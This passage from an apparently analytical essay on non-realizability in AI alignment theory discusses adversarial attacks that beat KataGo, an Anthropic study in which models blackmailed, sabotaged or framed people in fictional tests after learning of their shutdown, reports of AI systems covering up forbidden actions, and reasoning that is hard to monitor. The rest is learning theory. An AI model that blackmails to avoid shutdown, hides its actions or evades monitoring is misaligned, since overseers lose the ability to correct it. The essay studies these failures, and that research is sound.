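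| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, barred from passing early | None (network only) | 100% |
| Original network, barred from passing early | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original network | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |

Even at 4,096 positions per move, the original network was much stronger than the best human players.

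A missing hypothesis is unlikely to explain this failure. KataGo has the rules of Go built in, so it can compute exactly what position each move leads to. It had never played an opponent like the adversary, but perfect play in Go doesn't require a hypothesis about the opponent. The objective wasn't wrong either, since KataGo's training rewarded winning.

KataGo misjudges who is winning in certain positions. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and no usable network could hold the exact value of each, so in a loose sense the network is misspecified. But human experts understand the danger to the ring, so a better estimate is possible. Rings probably came up too rarely in self-play for KataGo to learn to judge them, which would make this mainly a case of too little relevant data. The later attacks suggest that the network's design may also make rings hard to judge.

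Matolcsi's policy failed completely when the observations alternated. He found that example contrived, but KataGo's training produced a similar flaw. KataGo is otherwise superhuman, but it has a serious weakness to a simple pattern. This came to light only when an opponent was trained to find such flaws. High average performance therefore can't replace a guarantee when someone may be looking for weaknesses.

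The result also supports Matolcsi's doubts about ideal agents. A minimax player would never lose a won game by misjudging a ring of stones, and idealised self-play would have removed the weakness. KataGo is superhuman but not close enough to either ideal to be free of it.

### Whether alignment training carries over

Go programs train on the game they will play, whereas developers of language models want the models to behave well in situations that nobody foresaw. In November 2025, Hubinger (evhub 2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. Whether the alignment of current models is good evidence about future ones depends on how well alignment training carries over to new situations.

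In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They used three fictional tests in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, a model working with a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

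Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing the unethical option in similar dilemmas. Training the model on these lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The AI still acted well in the new examples but gave better reasons, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

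A quite different set of examples worked best for its size. In these examples, the *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, so the AI never had to resist temptation itself.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions and reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
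| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, so its blackmail score was a poor guide to its behavior there.

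In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original misbehaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had gaps. They now think gaps were largely responsible, because almost all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They suggest that when a situation falls outside this training, the model falls back on the behaviour its original training text would lead one to expect of an AI, and much science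 fiction features AIs that behave badly. They support this with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

If they are right, a missing hypothesis didn't cause this failure either. The network could represent good behaviour, since three million tokens of advice were enough to bring it out. Too little of the training data was relevant, so the model relied on expectations from earlier training. According to the report on the experiments, these methods also wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards, but that failure would come from a wrong objective.

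In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the alignment data from that of the models' earlier expectations. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents about a Model Spec, a statement of how a model should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents described, so the alignment examples alone didn't determine what the models learned. More generally, as UK AISI points out, infinitely many functions fit any set of training data but differ elsewhere, and which one a model learns depends on its built-in preferences among them. A bigger hypothesis class doesn't help, because the existing class already contains the right answer, as it does with Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations of behaviour.

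A defender of Kosoy could answer that a learner whose training data leave out a situation has in effect assumed that the future will resemble its past, and that this assumption is misspecified. That is a fair use of "misspecified", but it would make almost every failure of machine learning a case of non-realizability. The diagnosis would then no longer help anyone choose a remedy, such as the better examples that helped in the blackmail tests.

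These results don't show that alignment training now generalises reliably. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they can't rule out situations in which a model would do serious harm. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the first describes the methods that did best on particular tests and the second describes experience with alignment training more widely.

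Lindsey also reports that behaviour is becoming a less complete guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Most of the evidence that deep learning copes with misspecification comes from watching what models do and reading what they write, so that evidence will become less reliable if those methods do.

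### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that data alone can't settle how a system will behave under new conditions, and that without an underlying theory it is very hard to be confident that a result will extend to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms. The experiments partly support her. Chen and colleagues checked their fixes on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is good evidence about models of that size but much weaker evidence about models a thousand times larger. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

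In her view, theory and experiment together can be very good at predicting new cases, even if the theory can't produce numbers by itself, so she isn't proposing to replace experiments. Experimenters can also find regularities before anyone has explained them, so her argument shows why a theory would be valuable, but not that it must deal with non-realizability first.

Kosoy also compares a theory of agents to the theory of heat. People who design engines reason better if they know concepts such as temperature and entropy, even when they don't calculate anything. This partially answers the Napoleon argument, because real engines are messy too. A heat engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvins can convert at most half of the heat it absorbs into work, however crude its design, and engineers learned this by studying an ideal engine. Theorems about what no agent can do would apply to a collection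 of heuristics in the same way. But Kosoy wants proofs that agents behave well, and we can't apply such a proof about an ideal agent to a real one until someone shows that the two are similar in the relevant respects.

Kosoy argues that such similarities exist. Evolution selected humans for their success at things like gathering berries and escaping from lions, but they can also write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some underlying guarantee of doing well in particular environments, including ones very different from those that shaped them. Humans are the kind of improvised minds Matolcsi means, so such a guarantee would have to cover improvised minds. But the example is about competence, and it gives no reason to expect that an agent's goals will stay what its designers intended when its circumstances change.

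Her other reply is that deep learning may already be doing something like what her theory describes. According to Matolcsi, she hopes that a mathematical theory of deep learning will show how neural networks approximate an ideal agent. This is plausible because no learning method succeeds in every possible world, so neural networks must be relying on some regularity in ours. They are also far smaller and faster than the universe they make predictions about, so they must be able to use that regularity without simulating the universe in full. Perhaps the world contains many patterns that a learner can describe while leaving everything else open. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are meant to express such patterns.

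If that is right, her theory could explain deep learning's success in a non-realizable world, and that success would no longer be an objection to it. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has shown that trained networks contain anything like infra-Bayesian hypotheses. Even a theory that explained why networks succeed might not produce a method that could compete with them. UK AISI lists part of this gap among its open problems. It asks for guarantees that apply to agents able to run on the most powerful real hardware, rather than to stand-ins such as Solomonoff induction, and cites Kosoy's proposals for simple languages of hypotheses as a possible starting point.

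### Which thesis the objection damages

The objection is strongest against the priority thesis. The failures examined here came mainly from gaps in the training data, and researchers made progress on them without solving non-realizability. They can continue that work now on the systems people use, but theorists don't yet know how to apply their results to those systems.

The objection does not refute the necessity thesis, which concerns what a mathematical theory of alignment must cover, because good performance is not such a theory. Someone who accepts the thesis can still doubt that alignment requires such a theory. KataGo's failure is a reason to want guarantees, but it would be just as good a reason if every problem were realizable. The root thesis is largely unaffected because it concerns puzzles about agents that reason about themselves and each other, which none of these experiments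 tested.

How much this objection weakens the priority thesis depends on how many chances developers will have to correct their mistakes. KataGo's lost games of Go did its developers almost no harm, and the people blackmailed in Anthropic's experiments were fictional. If a powerful AI's first serious failure made it impossible to retrain, developers would need to know beforehand how it would behave in situations missing from its training, and the case for working on theory early would be much stronger.

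## Objection: very large networks are realizable in effect

Another objection is that very large neural networks do have a true hypothesis. The classes that Kosoy considers learnable are small, such as Markov decision processes with few states. But the largest networks have around a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and seem able to represent almost anything. Perhaps a big enough network makes every problem realizable for practical purposes.

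People who argue this way may mean that the network can fit all its training data, that it can approximate any reasonable function, or that some setting of its parameters describes the true environment. Only the third is realizability, but the usual evidence supports the first two.

### Networks that fit everything

The best-known evidence about fitting comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one. A standard image network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned all 50,000 labels. On new photographs it was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted them perfectly, but it classified 86% to 89% of new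 photographs correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so about 103,000 parameters are enough to fit any labelling of 50,000 such images.

A network can fit its training data without finding the true rule. In the random-label experiment, the true rule was that each of the ten labels had a 10% chance, whatever the photograph showed. A network can easily represent this rule by giving every label a probability of 10% every time, so the true hypothesis was in its hypothesis class. But training found a different hypothesis, which fitted every training label and was wrong on about nine in ten new photographs.

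The results on true labels also puzzled theorists because classical learning theory guarantees good predictions on new data only if the class is too limited to fit random labels. Statisticians expected a larger class to *overfit*, or learn the accidents of the training data along with the pattern. As a network grows, its error on new data often does fall and then rise. But once the network is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, further growth can make the error fall again. Researchers call this *double descent*. They use the term *benign overfitting* when a model fits even the noise in its data and still predicts well.

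Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neither effect is special to neural networks. He fits curves with a polynomial of order 150, which can fit pure noise, but adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the penalty doubles with each order, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalized 512 times as heavily as an equal coefficient on x. When the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line, and high-order terms appear only when the data require them. Large networks seem similarly biased toward simple solutions. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fitted the training data, and the resulting network predicted new data about as well as a normally trained one.

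An old theorem makes this precise. It extends the earlier guarantee for a million candidate predictors to candidates with unequal weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and P is the candidate's weight, which the theorist must fix before seeing the data. A natural choice gives more weight to networks that compress to smaller files. If a network trained on 50,000 examples compresses to 1,000 bits, its error on new data is at most about eight percentage points above its training error, with 95% probability. If 1.6 million parameters take up 32 bits each and don't compress, the same formula gives a margin of about 1,900 percentage points, which is useless.

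Trained networks compress well. Wilson reports a bound of 16.6% on the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters, and informative bounds for language models with billions. Some recent bounds get tighter as models grow, because larger models can be compressed to smaller files after training.

This is real progress in explaining why large networks predict well, but it doesn't support realizability. As Wilson points out, the weights needn't include the true hypothesis. The theorem is an agnostic guarantee, and it applies to new examples from the same source as the training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the existence of a single fixed source a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

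They also doubt that simplicity explains as much as Wilson thinks. The length of a network's description depends on the code, and a different code would give other networks short descriptions. The theorem holds for any code chosen in advance, including one that gives bizarre networks short descriptions. So the success of deep learning also depends on the fact that networks with short descriptions in our usual codes predict well in our world. Wilson cites evidence that real data have this kind of simplicity. If so, large networks succeed partly because their inductive biases match regularities in the world, and the size of the class is only part of the explanation.

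### What a fixed network can represent

Universal approximation theorems, which date from the late 1980s, seem to give a stronger guarantee. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, some network matches the function to within that margin at every input in the range.

The size of that network depends on the function and the margin, so the theorem applies to networks of all sizes taken together. Any particular network is far more limited. One with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible settings and can represent at most that many functions. There are 2^(2⁴⁴) ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every combination of 44 binary inputs, and 2⁴⁴ is about 1.76 × 10¹³. The network therefore can't represent most yes-or-no functions of 44 binary inputs, which is fewer inputs than a 7-by-7 black-and-white image has pixels.

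Almost all the functions that a very large network can't represent are patternless, and nobody needs them. But some have short descriptions and are slow to compute. A network that performs two trillion operations per answer can't, in general, give the result of a calculation that needs 10³⁰ operations.

The environment of a deployed AI is full of calculations too large for it to perform. If a data centre runs 10,000 copies of one network, irreflexivity prevents any copy from working out step by step what all the others will do. Making the network larger or giving it more time to reason doesn't help, because the other copies get the same increase.

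A network could instead treat the other copies as partly random and assign sensible probabilities to what they do, as a good forecaster would. But the network's hypothesis is then an approximation, so the objection has to be revised to the claim that a close approximation is enough.

### The cost of being slightly wrong

An agnostic guarantee for an agent would ideally look like this:

regret ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + C × T × ε.

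Here T is the number of turns, ε is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis in the class, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. If ε is zero, this is the ordinary guarantee for a realizable problem, and average regret per turn shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the guarantee is only that average regret falls to C × ε. With C = 10, ε = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent might lose 0.01 on every turn indefinitely, which would usually be tolerable.

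But C can be large when actions have lasting consequences. Suppose an agent earns between 0 and 1 on each of H steps and evaluates a policy with a slightly wrong model. At every step, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within ε of the truth. The model has the starting state and the rewards right. After one step its probabilities for where the agent is are off by at most ε, after two steps by at most 2ε, and after t steps by at most tε, because each step adds at most ε of new error. The expected reward at that point is therefore also off by at most tε. Adding this up over all H steps limits the error in the total to

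ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2.

Theorists call this result the simulation lemma. For ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, it gives a bound of 499.5, about half the maximum total reward the agent could earn.

The simple bound is too pessimistic for long tasks because it counts some of the misassigned probability more than once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much probability the model still assigns correctly. At least a fraction 1 − ε of that probability remains correct at each step, so the error is at most H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε. With the same numbers, the bound is about 368.

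A single overlooked danger is enough to reach this limit. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step but has a 0.1% chance at each step of failing permanently, after which it earns nothing. A model that leaves out the failure is off by only 0.001 at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it predicts a total of 1,000, but the true average is about 632.

| Steps (ε = 0.001) | Simple bound | Exact limit | Exact limit as a share of the largest possible total |
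|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4.95 | 4.79 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 367.7 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 49,995 | 9,000 | 90% |

A wrong estimate harms the agent only if it changes a decision. Suppose the agent could choose a second machine that earns 0.9 per step and never fails. Under its model, the first machine earns 1,000 and the second 900, so it chooses the first. But the first really earns 632, so the agent loses 268. Lobel and Parr show that an agent following the best plan under a wrong model loses at most twice the limit on the evaluation error. The factor is two because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for a better one.

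An agent can tolerate some model error when one option is clearly best. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) treats tasks with a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, where a model's error over H steps is at most H × ε. The agent still picks the best option if that option leads the others by more than twice the error. Over ten steps with ε = 0.001, a lead of more than 0.02 is enough. Over 1,000 steps with the same ε, the bound on the error is 1, the full range of the score, so the agent is no longer guaranteed to pick the best option.

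### Finding the good approximation

These calculations assume that the agent already has a nearly correct model. But the agent first has to find one, and it may not be able to, even if the class contains a good approximation.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied agents that describe each situation and action with d numbers, called features, and estimate future reward as a weighted sum of them. The last layer of a neural network often works this way. They proved that if even the best weighted sum is off by more than roughly √(H/d), where H is the number of steps in each trial, the number of trials an agent needs can grow exponentially with H. This holds even if the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world and has only the rewards to learn. The result also covers neural networks, since they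 can represent weighted sums.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) reduces the difficulty to a one-step problem. If there are a trillion levers, of which one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, about 22,000 features are enough to give every lever a description that hardly overlaps with any other. Whichever lever pays, some weighted sum of the features gives exactly 1 for it and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other lever. The class of these weighted sums therefore always contains an estimate within 0.1 of the true payoff for every lever.

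If the payouts were *exactly* a weighted sum of the features, the agent could work out every payout from about 22,000 well-chosen tries. If the weighted sum can be off by up to 0.1, the agent can do little better than try the levers one by one, which takes half a trillion tries on average. The class contains a good approximation, but the agent can identify it only by finding the lever that pays.

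Lattimore and colleagues also show how to avoid the search by accepting a larger loss. If estimates using 100 features can be within 0.001 of the truth, about 630 tries are enough to find a lever within roughly 0.03 of the best, however many levers there are. For repeated play with noisy payouts, they prove a regret bound of the agnostic form, where C is close to √d, up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 features, the permanent loss is then on the order of ten times the approximation error.

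Ordinary prediction doesn't have this extra factor of √d. A predictor's score is its average error on the kind of examples it trained on, so errors on rare examples have little effect on the score. But an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward tends to pick actions whose reward is overestimated. Du and colleagues give a related explanation, that the agent has no information in advance about which situations require accurate estimates. A network's success at predicting text or labelling images is therefore weak evidence that a similar error would be harmless in an agent.

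For tasks with many steps, Kosoy cites *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) as one of the few results on non-realizable reinforcement learning. The paper covers agents that work backwards from the end of a task, using an estimate of future reward for one step to compute what the estimate for the step before should be. The result may fall outside the agent's class of estimates, and the largest possible gap between it and the nearest member of the class is the *inherent Bellman error*.

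Zanette and colleagues prove that, because of this error, the agent loses about √d times the gap for each step of an attempt at the task, where d is the number of features, and that no algorithm can do much better in general. For example, with 100 steps, 100 features and a gap of 0.0001, the loss is about 0.1 per attempt, leaving out constants and logarithms. Performance therefore declines gradually as the gap grows, as the objection needs. But besides lying near the true values, the class must nearly contain the result of every backward step from any of its members, because otherwise the errors can multiply from one step to the next. Zanette and colleagues also leave open whether their algorithm can run efficiently.

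### Doing without a model

Another approach is to seek only the best policy in some class, without assuming that the class contains an optimal policy or that the agent can model its environment. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) defend this approach in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* on the grounds that realizability "rarely holds in practice".

In the worst case, an agent with two actions and 50 steps may have to try a large share of the 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible action sequences, which is infeasible. Some policy classes are much easier. Suppose each policy takes action 1 in one particular situation and action 0 everywhere else. There may be billions of such policies, but each takes action 1 at most once per attempt, so only 51 sequences are possible.

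Jia and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called *spanning capacity*, the largest number of situation-action pairs that the policies in a class can reach at a single step in any environment without randomness. Low spanning capacity is both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning when the agent has a simulator that it can start from any situation. They prove that it is no longer sufficient when the agent has to start from the beginning each time, using a class that has low capacity but still requires an enormous number of attempts.

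Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that being able to return to any situation it has already seen isn't enough for an agent to learn efficiently, even if its policy class contains an optimal policy. Starting points spread well over the possible situations aren't enough either. An agent with both can learn efficiently, under a further condition on the starting points, in environments where a small number of hidden states produce all the observations. An AI company can give a model both kinds of help in a simulator, but nobody can return the real world to an earlier state.

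Developers often train a language model to earn high ratings while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Previous analyses of a method close to this one assumed that the learner's class contained the true reward function. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and derives regret bounds that include the size of the class's error. For problems with many steps, the theorem assumes some conditions about how well the learner can judge its own uncertainty. The algorithm also needs to be given the size of the error, defined as the largest over all situations and actions. A developer can measure average error on test data but usually cannot measure the largest error over every situation a model might face.

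### When small errors stay small

Short tasks are the easiest case. When ε × H is small, the share of the total at stake is about ε × H/2. To keep that share below 1% over 1,000 steps, the model's error at each step must be at most one part in 50,000.

Long tasks can also be safe if the environment shrinks small deviations. Suppose a model's temperature forecast for a room is off by ε degrees at each step, but a thermostat halves any existing difference. The total difference then never exceeds 2ε. If the environment doubled differences instead, the forecast would be off by about a million times ε after 20 steps. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that, in environments without randomness, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most a fixed multiple of the model's one-step errors, provided neither the environment nor the agent's policy magnifies small differences too much. Permanent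 failures are an exception, because a tiny difference can determine whether a machine keeps working or breaks.

How one measures distance matters just as much. Suppose a camera image has 10,000 dots, each black with probability 50%, independently of the others, and a model puts that probability at 51%. The model is off by only one percentage point on each dot, but it gives an 84% chance to more than 5,050 dots being black, when the true chance is about 16%. Measured over the whole image, ε is therefore about 0.68, and the simulation bound is too loose to be useful. When an observation has thousands of details, even an excellent network will be far from the truth by this measure.

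If the dots have nothing to do with the agent's reward, none of this matters, and we should measure error only on the features that affect decisions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Lobel and Parr's result that the simulation bound cannot be tightened: improvements have to come from which features the model learns to predict accurately. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* goes further, with models that estimate the final reward of each option directly. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the agent loses at most 2ε, however many steps the task takes. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses similarly leave part of the environment unspecified.

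But choosing the right features doesn't supply data about rare disasters. If a machine runs for N steps without failing, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/N. Establishing a rate below one in 50,000 takes about 150,000 steps without a failure, all in conditions like those the machine will meet later. An agent whose hypothesis class included the danger would have no more data, but it could still take the danger into account.

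One objection to the necessity thesis is that a theory could assume realizability and then limit the damage from being slightly wrong. This works for short tasks and for systems that correct small errors. But when an agent acts for a long time in a world where some failures are permanent, the limit on damage can still allow the loss of most of what the agent could have achieved.

Anyone who relies on such a limit has also stopped assuming realizability. A regret bound that includes the distance from the truth to the class is a guarantee for non-realizable problems, and it comes from ordinary reinforcement learning theory. Someone making the best version of this objection therefore accepts Kosoy's view of what a theory of alignment has to cover, but offers an alternative to infra-Bayesianism for covering it.

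## Objection: realizability can be built into the theory

A theorist could design a hypothesis class that includes everything relevant, rather than limit the damage from a missing hypothesis. Other agents as capable as the learner are the hardest things to include, because they have hypotheses about the learner too. If a theory can give each of these agents a "grain of truth" about the others, meaning a prior that assigns positive probability to how the others actually behave, then non-realizability is no longer an obstacle, at least inside the theory.

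### Why the simulation never ends

Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, play matching pennies. In each round, both choose heads or tails at the same time. Alice wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each has a copy of the other's code. Alice runs Bob's program to see what he will play and then plays the same. Bob runs Alice's program and plays the opposite.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses an infinite loop to explain why two agents are rarely realizable environments for each other. If Alice's program begins by running a copy of Bob's, and Bob's begins by running a copy of Alice's, no copy ever gets as far as choosing, because each is waiting for the one inside it. Faster computers don't help, because Alice's run would have to take more steps than Bob's, which it contains, and Bob's would have to take more steps than Alice's for the same reason.

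A time limit ends the loop but leaves one player with a bad model. If Alice gives up after a million steps and plays heads, Bob can finish simulating her in slightly more than a million steps and win every round.

Giving both players correct predictions from outside would also not help if those predictions were certain. If Alice knew that Bob would play heads, she would play heads. Bob, knowing that, would play tails, so Alice's prediction would have been wrong. Every other pair of certain predictions fails in the same way. The only stable outcome is for both to play heads half the time, so consistent predictions have to be probabilities.

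### An oracle that may toss a coin

Leike and colleagues replace simulation with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that any program can consult. A query consists of a program, an input for it and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and "no" if the probability is less than p. The program in the query may also consult the oracle, so Alice can query the oracle about Bob even though Bob is querying it about Alice.

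This seems to lead to a contradiction, because a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0, so the right answer was "no". If the oracle always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, so the right answer was "yes".

Letting the oracle answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold avoids the contradiction. If it tosses a fair coin, the program outputs a 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold, so a random answer is allowed. No other probability works: if the oracle answered "yes" 70% of the time, the program would output a 1 only 30% of the time, and the oracle would then have to answer "no" every time.

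Some programs run forever without producing any output. The oracle can divide the probability of this between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way that keeps its answers consistent. This is one reason why different reflective oracles can give different answers.

An agent can find a probability by asking about one threshold after another, since each answer halves the remaining range. Ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth. To choose between two actions whose values lie between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs a 1 with probability

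(1 + value of the first action − value of the second) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than one half. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes the first. If they are worth exactly the same, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal. In matching pennies, these random answers can supply the even mixture of heads and tails that the game requires.

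The hypothesis class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate. Leike and colleagues proved that such a program can also compute the Bayesian mixture over this class and the best policy for that mixture. An environment containing other Bayesian agents of the same kind is therefore in the class, so the agents have a grain of truth about each other, which two AIXI agents lack.

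This is a counterexample to one argument for the necessity thesis. Kosoy and Pathak argued that realizability fails when the environment contains agents as powerful as the learner, but it holds for agents that share a reflective oracle.

No ordinary program can do the oracle's job exactly, but Leike and colleagues describe one that approximates it. The program gives rough answers to the first k queries and checks them for consistency by running each program in those queries for k steps. If the answers pass, it adds another query and doubles the precision. If no extension passes, it revises an earlier answer. The answers converge, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. Mathematicians call such an oracle *limit-computable*.

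### What a grain of truth does for play

Kalai and Lehrer, who introduced the grain of truth, asked whether rational players would learn to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. They proved that in a repeated game, Bayesian players with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium, as long as they know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. For decades, though, the only classes known to satisfy this condition were small ones, like the strategies for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until some turn and then defect.

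Leike and colleagues stated that reflective oracles make Kalai and Lehrer's theorem apply to a very large class of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, say it didn't correctly formulate or prove this result, and they supply a proof. Their class contains all computable strategies, and the players don't have to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

Wyeth and colleagues also had to explain why older impossibility theorems don't rule this out. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games in which a tiny random amount is added to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players never randomize. In matching pennies, they must either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, which excludes arbitrary real-valued payoffs. For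 programs that never halt, the oracle can also adjust the probabilities it assigns until two actions are exactly tied. This answers the theorem, but it is hard to see what would produce such exact ties in a real agent.

The results are weaker when the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example using matching pennies, where the first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they don't. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing strategy. But each has a prior on which any deviation probably leads to zero reward forever, so neither deviates or finds out that this is false. Both priors have a grain of truth, and both players correctly predict what they see.

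Meulemans and colleagues prove a more general result. For any multi-agent environment and any deterministic policies, each agent can have beliefs that make its own policy look optimal and that its observations will never contradict. Some of those policies will be terrible, so a theory that guaranteed a grain of truth would still need an account of exploration or restrictions on the prior.

*Thompson sampling* is one such account. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all agents in any computable game do this, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each agent's policy is within that margin of the best response to the others approaches 1, even if the agents start out unaware that anyone else exists.

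That theorem compares an agent only with the best it could do from its present position. This is a large gap for alignment, because an agent that has already caused an irreversible disaster can still count as playing well if it makes the best of what is left. Thompson sampling can lead an agent into such a disaster, since it explores by acting on hypotheses that may be false.

### One oracle for everyone

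Kosoy raises a different objection in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which is that there are many reflective oracles and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. In effect, somebody has to coordinate the agents' designs centrally.

Suppose two drivers, Alice and Bob, meet on a road with no rules, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. An oracle could answer that both will keep left or that both will keep right, and either answer is consistent. If Alice's oracle gives the first answer and Bob's gives the second, Alice keeps left, certain that Bob will too, while Bob keeps right, certain that Alice will too, and they collide.

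Alice could learn from the collision if Bob's behaviour were in her hypothesis class, but it may not be. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, is computable with some reflective oracle. But there are uncountably many such distributions and only countably many programs that can use Alice's oracle, so her class always leaves out some of the agents that Bob could be.

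Wyeth and colleagues don't dispute any of this. They call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it "hard to see" how to justify it. They suggest it may be reasonable for an agent predicting itself and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture or parts of one mind. They also show that suitable strategies are limit-computable, but this doesn't help with coordination, because Alice and Bob still have to approximate the same oracle, and their answers may differ if they have run the approximation for different lengths of time.

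Meulemans and colleagues propose another kind of oracle. Their agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. The oracle answers questions about a single forecaster, a Bayesian mixture over programs that may consult that same oracle. It leaves out the probability of programs that get stuck instead of filling it in arbitrarily, which removes one source of disagreement between oracles.

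In other respects this design needs more coordination, because all the agents must share one prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors. Each program may also consult the oracle only a limited number of times for each bit of output. An agent can therefore plan a fixed number of steps ahead, and can increase that number over time, but it can't plan optimally over an infinite future.

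So much sharing is natural in one setting, where the AIs are instances of the same base model. A company that runs 10,000 copies of one network has already coordinated their design. Meulemans and colleagues observe that many AIs may be such instances. In their theory, two copies that play a prisoner's dilemma can each take their own choice as evidence of what the other will do, and so cooperate.

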